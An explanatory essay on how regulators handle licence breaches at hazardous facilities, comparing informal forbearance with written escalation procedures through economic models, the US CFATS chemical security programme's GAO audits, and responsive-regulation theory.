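# Written escalation rules and informal forbearance in the licensing of high-risk technologies

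## What can a regulator do when a licence holder breaks the rules?

Most governments require a licence for activities that could kill many people or contaminate a wide area if something went wrong, such as running a nuclear reactor or dealing in explosives. To keep a licence, an operator must continue to meet the requirements attached to it, called licence conditions. When an operator fails to meet one, the regulator must decide how harshly to respond and how long to wait. It can follow a written procedure that fixes the next, harsher step in advance, or it can decide case by case, which often means giving the operator more time.

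### Licences and lawsuits

Licences go by many names. Under the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, permits, certificates, registrations and charters all count as licences. Nuclear regulators often use the word "authorization", which the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *GSG-13 Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* treats as a synonym for licence or permit.

A licensed operator breaks the law as soon as it runs without a required safeguard, even if nothing goes wrong. Most everyday activities need no licence. People owe each other a general duty not to cause injury, and under accident law the legal system comes into play only once harm has occurred (Shavell 2003).

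The case for stepping in early is that the threat of lawsuits alone can leave firms taking too little care. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a firm that spends an amount x on care, where p(x), the probability of an accident, falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that fears only a lawsuit instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that anyone sues and y is the value of everything the firm owns. If a hypothetical firm with assets of £100 million could do £1 billion of damage, and its victims would sue half the time, it would take care as though the damage were £50 million.

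A regulator can close that gap by making a standard of care a condition of entry. But because it cannot observe how much harm each firm could cause, it sets one standard suited to the average firm, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the most dangerous. In Shavell's model, regulation works better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, when firms' assets are small relative to the harm, or when firms pose similar risks. Using both regulation and liability is often better than using either alone. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell argues that governments broadly follow this logic, since they regulate most heavily where the hazards to health or the environment are large.

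In practice, some firms operate below the standard, although the model assumes that none do. An unenforced licence condition loses much of the advantage, because the operator goes back to weighing the £50 million.

### How a breach comes to light

A noncompliance is any failure to meet a legal requirement or licence condition, including a missed deadline. The IAEA's *Regulatory Enforcement Policy Development and Implementation*, a 2025 guide that gives expert opinion and does not bind member states, lists several ways regulators find out about noncompliances: inspections, the operator's own reports, accidents, failed tests of safety equipment, information from suppliers, and whistleblowers.

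Before it can bring a case based on a finding, the regulator has to establish which condition the operator broke, for how long, whether it did so on purpose, and whether it should have reported the breach. The IAEA warns that this can take months or years in the most complex cases, so a regulator that looks idle may still be collecting evidence strong enough to withstand an appeal. In the meantime, it can ask the operator to put temporary safeguards in place.

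The regulator then judges how serious the breach is. The IAEA guide outlines three levels, from a serious risk to people or the environment (level 1) to a lapse with little potential for harm (level 3). A missed deadline can be level 1 or level 2, depending on the danger it leaves in place. Inspection reports normally omit lapses below level 3, although the operator must still correct them. Omitting them saves paperwork but probably makes it harder to notice when the same small lapse keeps recurring.

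### The measures, from mild to severe

Regulators in different countries and industries have a broadly similar set of tools.

| Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Advice | An inspector explains what is wrong and how to put it right |
| Warning letter | The regulator puts the breach in writing and sets out what may follow |
| Corrective action plan | The operator commits to particular repairs by particular dates |
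| Extended deadline | The regulator allows more time for the same repairs |
| Follow-up inspection | Inspectors return to see whether the operator has done the work |
| Binding order | The operator must by law do something, or stop doing it |
| Fine | The operator pays a penalty |
| Suspension | The operator must stop some or all of the activity for a time |
| Revocation | The operator loses the licence |

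Binding orders, fines, suspensions and revocations are formal enforcement actions, which means they have legal force. The table lists the milder measures in rough order. An extended deadline places no burden on the operator, and it appears below the warning letter only because it tends to come later in a case. Scholars often draw the full range of measures as an "enforcement pyramid", with persuasion at the wide base and revocation at the tip.

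Regulators need not start with the mildest measure. Natural Resources Wales' *Enforcement and sanctions policy* lists advice, warnings, notices and the revocation of permits together as options, and a proportionate response may be advice in one case and prosecution in another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the word "escalated" only for its more serious measures, which its *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions* says include the more serious notices of violation, fines, and orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The label describes how serious the measure is and does not mean that milder steps came first. There are few such actions. *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives 71 for 2025 and 73 for 2024, including those against individuals.

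Mild measures, such as advice and warnings, can affect how a regulator responds to later breaches. England's Environment Agency (2026) put a draft enforcement policy out for consultation in August. Under the draft, an inspector's advice would include what the operator must do, by when, and what will happen otherwise. The agency would keep warnings on file and take them into account if the operator broke the rules again.

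The law may delay severe sanctions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency must give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes the licence, unless the breach was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of the ATF, the US bureau that licenses explosives dealers, applies the same principle and gives the licence holder 15 days to respond to the notice.

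### Forbearance, waivers and escalation procedures

The licence of a hypothetical ammonia plant requires it to replace a worn emergency shut-off valve on a storage tank by 1 March. On 2 March the old valve is still there.

A regulator that could fine a plant for a faulty valve may instead choose to wait while the plant finds a new one. This is called forbearance, which means choosing not to use a lawful sanction, usually while waiting for the operator to correct the fault. Forbearance is informal if the regulator decides case by case, with no written rule on when it may hold back, for how long, or what ends the wait.

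Forbearance differs from a waiver or exemption, which changes the requirement itself. If the regulator had formally excused the plant in February from the 1 March deadline, the plant would not have been in breach. Under forbearance the plant remains in breach, and the regulator can usually still decide to act. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), makes the same distinction between excusing someone in advance and declining to act after a violation. It advises agencies to set standards for waivers, announce how long each one lasts, treat similar parties alike and explain their decisions in writing. It also suggests that an agency that keeps granting the same waiver should consider rewriting the regulation. This advice covers only waivers, so it does not apply when an agency simply takes no action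 over a missed deadline, even though the plant's neighbours may see no difference.

An escalation procedure is a written rule for what happens after a breach. It fixes which facts move a case to a stronger measure, by when, and who may decide otherwise. The trigger is the fact that starts a step, here the missed deadline of 1 March. The plant then has a remedy period, perhaps 60 days, to fit the valve. If it fails to do so, the default step falls due, for instance a binding order to empty the tank. An authorised official can still make a recorded deviation, which means holding back the order and signing a written statement of the reasons, for example that the valve maker's factory burned down. The regulator also keeps a tracking register, a central record of every open noncompliance with its deadline, extensions and closure. The register lets a manager see that the plant is on its third extension,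 even if a different inspector granted each one.

None of this settles how strict the regulator should be. The remedy period could be a week or a year. The same plant can meet four quite different regulators:

| | Written rule, recorded decision | No written rule, no record |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | The plant has 90 days, provided it keeps the tank half empty. The register shows the end date. On day 91 the regulator orders the tank shut unless a named official signs reasons for waiting. | An inspector accepts the plant's explanation by phone and agrees to look again in the summer. In the summer a colleague agrees to look again in the autumn. Nobody has set an end date. |
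| **Harsh** | The plant has seven days. On day eight the regulator suspends its permission to use the tank and enters the decision in the register. | A senior official suspends the licence on 2 March. A plant across the river missed the same kind of deadline last year and got a friendly phone call. No document explains the difference. |

The rows of the table differ in how much the regulator tolerates, and the columns in whether anyone else can find out why. A written rule may well be too lenient, for example if it lets a plant run for 90 days with a worn valve when 10 would be right, but critics can see the limit and dispute it. When inspectors extend a deadline by phone, outsiders cannot tell whether they are exercising patient judgement or neglecting the problem. Any programme that handles violations case by case, as the US chemical security programme did, has this difficulty. Harsher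 responses do not solve it, because a plant that loses its licence overnight may suspect a grudge, and the IAEA guide treats similar responses to similar breaches as a basic matter of fairness. To revoke a licence that quickly, a US agency would also need to show that the breach was wilful or that the public interest or safety required it to act without notice.

Regulators seldom fit into one cell. The NRC shows leniency under a written rule when it issues a "notice of enforcement discretion", in which it agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a time. It revised its guidance for these notices in February (NRC, 2026). Some penalties in the English draft are mandatory, which puts them in the harsh and written cell. The draft's warnings fall somewhere between the columns, because the Environment Agency would record each one but a further breach only "may influence" what it does next.

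### Why hazardous technologies make the choice hard

Forbearance is hard to judge from experience because major accidents are rare. Suppose that a sound valve keeps the plant's yearly chance of a major leak at 1 in 10,000 and that the worn one raises it to 1 in 1,000. The plant is now ten times as likely to have a major leak, but it will still get through a year of extensions without one 999 times out of 1,000. Nearly every act of forbearance will therefore seem justified, and an inspector who relies on experience will conclude that waiting is safe, even though a major leak could do harm that no fine could compensate for.

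High-risk technologies have few licence holders. The IAEA guide allows that a simpler enforcement policy may be enough in a country with only a handful of facilities. This has some merit, since everyone involved can know every case. But with so few cases, the regulator has little to compare a new one with, so it is hard to tell whether two plants were treated differently for a good reason.

Operators usually know more about their own plant than the regulator does, as in Shavell's model. Their engineers know, for example, how worn a valve is and whether a supplier is really late. The regulator may know other things, such as what has failed elsewhere, and an extended version of the model allows for knowledge on both sides. But the regulator still relies heavily on what operators choose to tell it, and if it punishes every breach they report, they may report fewer. This is one reason to consider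 who found the breach and whether the operator reported it, both of which are on the IAEA's list of factors in choosing a measure.

The IAEA guide advises against fines so large that they put an operator out of business or leave it unable to work safely; a regulator that wants the activity to end should use an order. But closing a facility may cut off medical treatment that patients depend on, and shutting down a nuclear power plant at once may put it into an unsafe state. The hazard also remains after a licence is revoked, and under the IAEA's *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, an operator that loses its operating licence should normally remain responsible for the safety of the site.

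In such cases, the IAEA guide allows a milder response than immediate closure. The regulator might permit a planned shutdown, or let a facility without a valid licence keep running with extra staff and more frequent tests of vital equipment, then fine it so that it does not profit from the breach. The guide treats this as a last resort. The regulator must be clearly satisfied that the alternative is consistent with safety, and must document and justify its decision and make it available to interested parties.

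## What happened when chemical security violations were handled case by case?

From 2007 to 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) regulated security at high-risk chemical facilities through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The programme aimed to stop terrorists from releasing dangerous chemicals on site or stealing them to make weapons. In 2013 DHS began inspecting facilities to see whether they had made the improvements they had promised, but it had no written procedure for dealing with those that had not. Officials decided each case separately. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the inspectors' reports.

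### How a facility's own deadlines became binding

Any facility that held one of 322 listed chemicals above a set quantity had to report it to DHS in an online survey. The rule could cover universities and food factories as well as chemical plants. By 2015 about 37,000 facilities had sent in the survey, and DHS classed about 2,900 of them as high-risk and sorted these into four tiers.

This sorting relied heavily on what facilities reported about themselves. For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), auditors took a random sample of surveys and recalculated the distance within which a toxic cloud could cause serious injury or death. They estimated that at least 44% of facilities with a toxic release threat had misreported this distance. One facility with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the distance should have been at least 2.4. Some dangerous facilities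 may therefore have escaped the stricter rules. GAO's best estimate was 85, but its sample was small and the true number could have been anywhere from 2 to 543.

A high-risk facility had to assess its own weaknesses and write a site security plan. DHS set 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fencing, access and cybersecurity, and let each facility choose how to meet them. The plan listed the measures already in place and those the facility would add, with a date for each addition. DHS reviewed the plan on paper, sent inspectors to check it against the site, and then issued a letter of approval. The dates for new measures commonly fell 6 to 12 months after approval.

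An approved plan worked much like a set of licence conditions, although facilities could keep operating while they waited for approval. In 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need seven to nine years to clear its backlog of plans. Officials told GAO that they regarded the plan as a contract, and that a facility was noncompliant if it missed a date in the plan. A facility would have found it hard to call the deadline unreasonable, since it had proposed the date itself.

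DHS also had strong sanctions. Under the CFATS regulation, it first had to give a noncompliant facility written notice, a chance to discuss the problem, and a time frame for fixing it. It could then issue an order, and if the facility violated the order, DHS could fine it up to $25,000 a day or shut it down. But DHS had no written rule on when to move from one step to the next.

### What the auditors found in 2015

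By April 2015 DHS had carried out compliance inspections at 83 of the 1,727 facilities with approved plans, or about one in twenty. GAO analysed the 69 inspection reports that were complete in February. In 34 of them, the facility had missed the deadline for at least one planned measure. The inspectors' recommendations varied.

| What inspectors recommended | Number of facilities |
|---|---|
| An enforcement action and another inspection | 1 |
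| Another inspection only | 12 |
| Neither | 21 |

As of May 2015, DHS had not issued any orders as a result of a compliance inspection. In the one case where inspectors wanted enforcement, senior officials decided to work with the facility instead. All 34 facilities needed more time, from three weeks to another year.

The 34 of 69 inspected facilities counted as noncompliant include any that had missed even one measure, and GAO did not break the cases down by how dangerous the gaps were. The rate of about half may also be too high for the programme as a whole. By 2018 DHS was choosing which facilities to inspect first partly by how many improvements they still had to make. If it was already doing so in 2014, the inspected facilities would have had more deadlines to miss than most.

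The wide range of extensions may also have been justified. A perimeter fence takes longer to build than a lock takes to change, and GAO accepted that the time allowed might reasonably vary widely from case to case. GAO objected that nobody could check whether the differences were justified. DHS tracked each late facility through that facility's inspection report, which officials kept open until the problem was fixed, and the department's case management system could not track noncompliant facilities separately. In March 2015 DHS gave inspectors new guidance on how to submit reports, but it did not cover how much extra time to allow. A manager who wanted to know whether two similar facilities had received similar extensions would probably have had to read the reports one by one.

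DHS officials told GAO that working with facilities had been more productive than enforcement, that inspectors and headquarters staff considered how serious each gap was and how quickly the facility could close it, and that the existing way of tracking cases was good enough. They may have been right, but DHS had never issued an order after a compliance inspection, so it had no enforcement cases of that kind to compare with its results. Officials also acknowledged that a facility remained vulnerable until it had put the missing measures in place, so a one-year extension left it vulnerable for another year.

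GAO had no comparison either. It judged DHS against federal standards under which agencies should document their decisions so that others can reproduce and defend them. It did not try to show that facilities would have complied sooner under a written rule, or that any extension had led to a theft or an attack. So although the audit is good evidence that DHS could not explain its leniency, it does little to show that the leniency was a mistake.

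GAO's better argument was that case-by-case handling would become harder as the number of cases grew. A few officials can keep track of 34 late facilities from memory, but DHS still had most of its high-risk facilities left to inspect.

### How missed deadlines dropped out of the statistics

Congress and the public could not have learned of the extensions from the department's main performance figure. Each year, DHS reported the percentage of performance standards that the riskiest facilities, those in tiers 1 and 2, had met. It described these standards as implemented and verified, but officials told GAO that they counted a planned measure as complete once the date in the plan had passed, and that they did not correct the figure if an inspector later found that the facility had missed the date.

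Suppose that all 18 standards apply to a facility that already meets 15 and has promised to meet the other three by 30 June. On 1 July DHS would have recorded 18 out of 18, or 100%. If an inspector found in August that the facility had done none of the promised work, the true figure would have been 83%, but the official one would have stayed at 100%.

The officials explained that they had designed the measure before compliance inspections began, when they had no results to include, and that they later thought they had done too few inspections to produce meaningful data. But because the measure left out inspection results, an inspector could give a facility another year without changing the statistics. GAO concluded that DHS might have overstated its progress in reducing risk.

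### When did the legal clock start?

In December 2014, during GAO's audit, Congress passed a law that seemed to leave much less room for informal forbearance. Its enforcement provisions, codified as section 624 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, took effect in January 2015.

| Step | What had to happen first | Time limit | Did DHS have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice, with a chance to consult | DHS determines that the facility is not in compliance | Notice within 14 days of the determination | Yes |
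| Order to comply | The same determination | The facility's deadline can be at most 180 days after the order | Yes |
| Fine, closure order or both | The facility remains noncompliant after these steps, or violates the rules repeatedly | None | No |
| Emergency order | DHS determines that there is an imminent threat of death, serious illness or severe injury | Can take effect at once | No |

Under the old regulation, issuing an order to comply was optional. Section 624 made it mandatory and limited the time allowed to fix a violation to 180 days, about half the longest extension GAO found.

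However, both compulsory steps depended on a determination that the facility was not in compliance, and section 624 set no deadline for making one. Suppose inspectors visited a facility on 1 March and found that a promised alarm was missing. DHS guidance gave them 25 business days to send in their report, which takes the case to early April. If managers made a determination and issued an order the same day, the facility would have until early October at the latest. But if they made no determination and agreed that the facility could install the alarm by the following March, neither the 14-day nor the 180-day period would begin. A smaller gap remained even after a determination, because the 14-day limit applied only to the notice and Congress set no deadline for issuing the order.

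DHS may have had less freedom than this. Its officials accepted that a facility that missed a date in its plan was noncompliant, so a manager who approved a report recording a missed date had arguably already made the determination and had to issue an order. DHS does not appear to have read the law this way. Four months after section 624 took effect, it had issued no orders following compliance inspections, although some of the 34 facilities probably still had work to do. In mid-2015 officials told GAO that they expected to make only minor changes to their procedures to fit the new law.

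Section 624 therefore seems to have left DHS free, in practice, to decide when the clock started. Some freedom is reasonable in complicated cases, but an inspector can quickly establish that a fence is missing. If Congress had started the clock on the date in the facility's plan, or on the day of the inspection, DHS would have had to make a visible decision to stop it.

At least 50 of the 74 inspections that DHS had carried out by February 2015 took place before October 2014, when section 624 was not yet law. The 2015 audit therefore does not establish that DHS ignored the section.

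### New procedures and a puzzling fall in violations

GAO recommended that DHS document how it would track noncompliant facilities and make sure they complied. DHS agreed, and finished in October 2018. According to the online follow-up to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), DHS updated its enforcement procedure in May 2017 to set out who was responsible for starting and resolving enforcement cases. In October 2018 it updated its inspection procedure to include timelines for checking planned measures and to explain when inspectors should grant an extension or recommend enforcement. DHS also changed its report template to list every planned measure automatically and require a completion date for each, and began to track how promptly facilities completed their measures.

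Together these changes gave CFATS most of an escalation procedure, including something close to a tracking register, though GAO's account does not mention recorded deviations. DHS had fixed its performance measure much earlier, by requiring officials from December 2015 to verify a planned security measure before counting it.

In February 2019, GAO auditors were still checking whether the new procedures were sufficient, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO testimony to a House committee (Anderson, 2019). GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented because the changes to the procedures matched what it had asked for, but it did not report whether extensions had become shorter or more consistent.

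GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) gives some compliance figures for the years after the first audit. DHS conducted 3,553 compliance inspections between October 2013 and May 2018, with the annual number rising from 50 in the first fiscal year to 1,571 in 2017. Fewer than 1% led to a determination that a facility was not in compliance, and DHS required corrective action at only two facilities, both in the lowest-risk tier. At one, inspectors could not find the chain-link fence or the gate alarm described in the security plan. At the other, they could not confirm that the intrusion detection system worked, and an outsider may have had access to the chemicals without a proper background check. Both facilities corrected the faults.

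The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that noncompliance fell from one facility in two to almost none. In 2015 GAO counted every facility that had missed a deadline, whereas in 2018 it counted only cases in which DHS had made a formal determination of noncompliance. The later total covers all the inspections in the first audit, except any carried out in September 2013, yet it includes only two facilities that DHS officially found noncompliant. DHS must therefore have made no such determination for most of the 34 late facilities. The low figure is what one would expect if DHS kept determinations for unusual cases and dealt with ordinary lateness informally.

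DHS officials explained the small number of corrective actions differently, saying that they worked with facilities to help them comply. This explanation has some support, since DHS had begun to call facilities before inspections to help them prepare and made more advisory visits. Facilities may well have missed fewer deadlines as a result, but one cannot tell from a count of formal determinations. The figures also stop in May 2018, five months before DHS adopted its rules on extensions, so they cannot be used to judge whether those rules worked.

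GAO also interviewed 11 trade associations for the 2018 report. Seven said that changes had improved the inspection process, while three complained that inspectors applied the performance standards inconsistently. DHS replied that the standards were deliberately flexible, so a large campus might sensibly protect individual buildings rather than fence its whole perimeter. The associations represent the regulated companies and were not a random sample. Still, their complaint resembles the one in the first audit. In both cases, outsiders could not easily tell sensible flexibility from arbitrary treatment.

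### The end of the programme and its data

Congress had authorised CFATS only for limited periods. The 2014 law gave it four years and a law of January 2019 added 15 months. Its authority finally expired on 28 July 2023, when the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency by then running it, lost its power to demand security plans, carry out CFATS inspections or order facilities to correct faults. Facilities now decide what security they need, with voluntary help from CISA.

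Three years later, auditors preparing GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, asked to see the old CFATS data, including the numbers of inspections and enforcement violations, so they could study the effects of ending the programme. They found that CISA no longer kept the data in a readily accessible format for review. They also judged the data insufficiently reliable, because CISA no longer maintained them in a way that reasonably ensured their quality. GAO did not say that CISA had destroyed the records, so they may still be recoverable.

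For now, this makes it very hard to tell whether the 2018 procedures worked. For each late measure, a researcher would want to know the original deadline, every extension, the date the facility finished the work, and how serious the gap was. If the rules on extensions had an effect, facilities with similar gaps should have received more similar amounts of time after October 2018 than before. A researcher could also check whether facilities finished sooner, but that would be harder to interpret. DHS had introduced a new risk assessment method in 2016, which moved more than 1,300 facilities to a different tier and brought hundreds of others into the high-risk group, and it was giving facilities more help at the same time. Any of these changes might have affected how quickly facilities caught up.

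GAO's reports show that DHS replaced an unwritten practice with a written one, but they cannot show that this made chemical facilities safer. Evidence on whether written rules improve compliance has to come mainly from other industries. What happened to the data also suggests that a regulator should not hold the only usable copy of its tracking register, since the programme may close before anyone has studied the register.

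## Why do regulators prefer persuasion and extra time?

Many regulators, like the DHS officials, prefer working with a late facility to punishing it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) observed that most regulators believed in persuasion, while most of the academics who studied them believed in tough sanctions. The academics tended to think industry had "captured" the regulators, who had come to serve the firms they were supposed to control. The regulators tended to think the academics did not know how to get results.

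The regulators have a good case for trying persuasion first and punishing soon afterwards if it fails, but a much weaker one for open-ended extensions.

### What inspectors gain by holding back

Rules cover only the dangers that their writers foresaw. *Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982) argues that an inspector who enforces every regulation may miss a more serious hazard that no rule mentions, and will annoy the firm. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a Californian manufacturer that was supposed to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The firm convinced the local agency that using a thicker oil would cut emissions more than a scrubber would, and saved millions of dollars. Scholz calls this an extreme case. More often, an inspector ignores technical violations on a building site because the contractor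 takes sensible precautions and fixes glaring faults at once.

Friendly inspectors also hear more. Braithwaite spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors who behaved like police officers got little of this information. But the tip-off was worth giving only because the inspector had some power to insist on the repair. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some informants come forward because they fear punishment themselves, and they would not fear an agency that never punished anyone.

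Regulators also prefer persuasion because it preserves goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite report that nursing homes often agreed to expensive changes even where the regulator never prosecuted. Managers said they complied because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what residents needed. Executives may flatter themselves in interviews, as Ayres and Braithwaite accept, but it is harder to dismiss the evidence that they made expensive changes with almost no legal risk. Managers who feel accused of bad faith may stop cooperating, and Bardach and Kagan found that firms under punitive regulators taught one another how to resist. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite dozens of psychology studies in which rewards, surveillance and even deadlines weakened people's motivation once the pressure was gone. Much of this research involved children and students, so it may not apply well to chemical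 companies.

Punishment also takes up staff time. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines if it prosecutes first. An agency that settles most cases with a conversation can visit more sites.

Finally, regulators may be unwilling to use the strongest sanctions, since closing a plant also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that some agencies' only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence, which is politically impossible for all but the worst offences. A broadcaster that breaks a minor rule knows that nobody will take it off the air. An agency with only this power may appear patient when it has no usable sanction.

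### Why don't firms exploit a lenient regulator?

Scholz wanted to explain why so many firms comply when a lenient inspector gives them the chance to cheat. He described enforcement as a game in which the firm either complies in good faith or evades, and the agency is either flexible or strict. The table gives his illustrative figures for the pollution removed each year and the firm's annual costs. He based the top-left and bottom-right cells loosely on two Californian cases, and the other two cells are hypothetical.

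| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes an extra 25 tons by being strict. They therefore end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

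The outcome can change if the agency and the firm meet repeatedly. Under a "tit for tat" strategy, the agency starts out flexible, then is strict after each round in which the firm evades and flexible after each round in which it complies. A firm that evades gains $1 million immediately but faces a strict agency in the next round. It can then return to compliance, which costs $4 million that round instead of $2 million, or keep evading at $3 million a round forever.

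Let w be the value today of a dollar due next round. Evading once is worthwhile only if 1 > 2w, and evading forever only if 1 > w/(1 − w). Both conditions fail when w is above 0.5, so the firm does better to comply from the start. Scholz estimated w at about 0.8 for a typical industrial company, based on what such companies paid for capital. Only firms that were desperate for cash or did not expect to see the regulator again would evade.

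This argument for leniency works even if firms care only about money, but it assumes that the agency learns at the end of each round what the firm did. Many inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, told Bardach and Kagan that an opportunistic firm had duped them at least once, after good behaviour made their inspections more casual. By 2015, DHS had inspected few of the facilities it regulated, and it could not retaliate against breaches it had not seen.

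Delay can also make evasion profitable. If w is 0.8 for a single year and the agency takes four years to notice and respond, the relevant figure falls to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is too low to deter evasion. Tit for tat therefore requires the agency to retaliate quickly as well as forgive quickly.

### The enforcement pyramid, step by step

Ayres and Braithwaite turned this idea into a theory called responsive regulation, in which the regulator adjusts its response to how the firm behaves. Its best-known part is the enforcement pyramid, which has persuasion at the bottom and is widest there because most cases should end at that stage. At the ammonia plant with the worn valve, an inspector would begin by explaining the danger and asking for a repair. If the plant did nothing, the agency would send a warning letter. Next would come a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then a shutdown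 or temporary suspension of the licence, and finally permanent revocation. If the plant fitted a new valve at any stage, the agency would stop escalating and go back to treating it as cooperative.

With several steps, the agency nearly always has a threat it could plausibly carry out. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin in which a firm may gain by stalling even when compliance is worth its cost, because negotiation postpones the expense and may win concessions. Steps that raise the penalty in the meantime remove that gain.

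The top of the pyramid is for firms that do not respond to the lower steps. Some owners would rather go out of business than obey an inspector. A fine will not change their minds, but taking away their licence at least stops them from doing harm. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that an agency can settle more cases by talking when its final sanction is harsher.

Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence for this was suggestive at best. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law, and found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs. Firms may have obeyed these agencies at once because they feared those powers, but the agencies may equally have been timid and their powers too drastic to use. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how effective the agencies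 were.

Some regulators get firms to comply even though their harshest penalties are weak. In *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), the British scholar Keith Hawkins studied water pollution inspectors whose court cases ended in tiny fines. The inspectors instead stressed the humiliation of appearing in court, and acted as though a firm that held out would inevitably face something unpleasant. This worked as long as firms believed it. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it would work for long in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined firm could expose the bluff.

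The pyramid sets the order of the steps but not their timing. Ayres and Braithwaite want escalation to be patient but inexorable, with plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step. They do not say how much time is enough, or who decides that persuasion has failed. A regulator could therefore claim to be following the pyramid while staying at the bottom for years. An escalation procedure would have to specify both the time allowed and who makes that decision.

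### What forgiving a first offence can achieve

The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the penalties it could expect to impose were small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms complied much of the time. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory Dealing*, call this the Harrington paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who proposed a solution in 1988. As Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe his model, the regulator divides firms into a cooperative group, which it rarely inspects, and an uncooperative group, which faces much heavier enforcement. The threat of being moved to the second group can then deter violations more than the fine itself does.

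In a hypothetical case, compliance costs a firm 10 per period and the largest fine the law allows is 8. A firm that thinks only about the current period will never comply, even if inspectors come every period.

Now suppose that the regulator sorts firms into two groups:

- **Ordinary firms** have a 0.25 chance of an inspection each period. If an inspector catches one cheating, the regulator forgives the violation but moves the firm to the watched group.
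- **Watched firms** get an inspection every period. A watched firm that cheats pays 8 and stays where it is. One that complies has a 0.5 chance of returning to the ordinary group.

A cost next period counts for 0.9 of the same cost now. Consider a firm that cheats while it is ordinary and complies while it is watched. Let G be its total expected cost, from now on, if it starts in the ordinary group, and W the same if it starts in the watched group:

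G = 0.9 × (0.25W + 0.75G)

W = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5G + 0.5W)

Solving these gives G ≈ 29.0 and W ≈ 41.9. A watched firm that cheats once and then complies would pay 8 + 0.9W, or about 45.7, which is more than W. It therefore complies, even though compliance costs more than the fine, because complying is the only way to stop being watched. An ordinary firm still prefers to cheat, because complying for one period would raise its total from 29.0 to 10 + 0.9G, or about 36.1.

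Each period, a quarter of ordinary firms become watched and half of watched firms return to ordinary status. In the long run, a third of firms are watched, so firms comply about a third of the time. The regulator forgives ordinary firms and watched firms obey, so it never collects a fine, and an auditor who looked only at fines would think the regulator was doing nothing.

Suppose the regulator loses track of its cases, or keeps granting one more chance, and moves only one in five of the violators it catches into the watched group. The chance that an ordinary firm becomes watched drops from 0.25 to 0.05 per period. Watched firms still do best to comply, but only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5) of firms are watched, so compliance falls to about 9%. Inspections fall by only about a third, because inspectors still visit ordinary firms as often as before.

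Of two regulators that forgive every first violation, one remembers each violation and follows through, while the other usually forgets. A tracking register would therefore be essential to the first regulator's kind of leniency. An inspector who forgives a missed deadline by phone without recording it is behaving like the second regulator.

Forgiveness also matters later. If the regulator never released a watched firm, the firm would cheat, because complying would cost it 10 per period forever and cheating would cost it 8.

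The exact figures warrant caution. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, with participants moving between two inspection groups. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and the researchers attributed this to people not being perfectly rational. Saving threats for repeat offenders may also be a mistake, since Shimshack and Ward (2018) estimated that an extra sanction under the US Clean Water Act deterred ten times as many violations when aimed at infrequent violators.

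A more basic problem for dangerous technologies is that the better regulator in the example still puts up with violations two thirds of the time. That might be tolerable for late paperwork, but not for missing emergency valves. A regulator that can close a plant is also not limited to a fine of 8, unless everyone knows it will never close one.

### Capture, favouritism and the temptation to wait

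The conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also make it easier for the firm to capture the regulator. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that Australian agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few firms or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Scholz's theory predicts this, because people who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate. Capture theory predicts it too, so the pattern cannot be used to distinguish cooperation from capture. High-risk industries often meet several of these conditions, since they have few licence holders and need inspectors with specialist knowledge.

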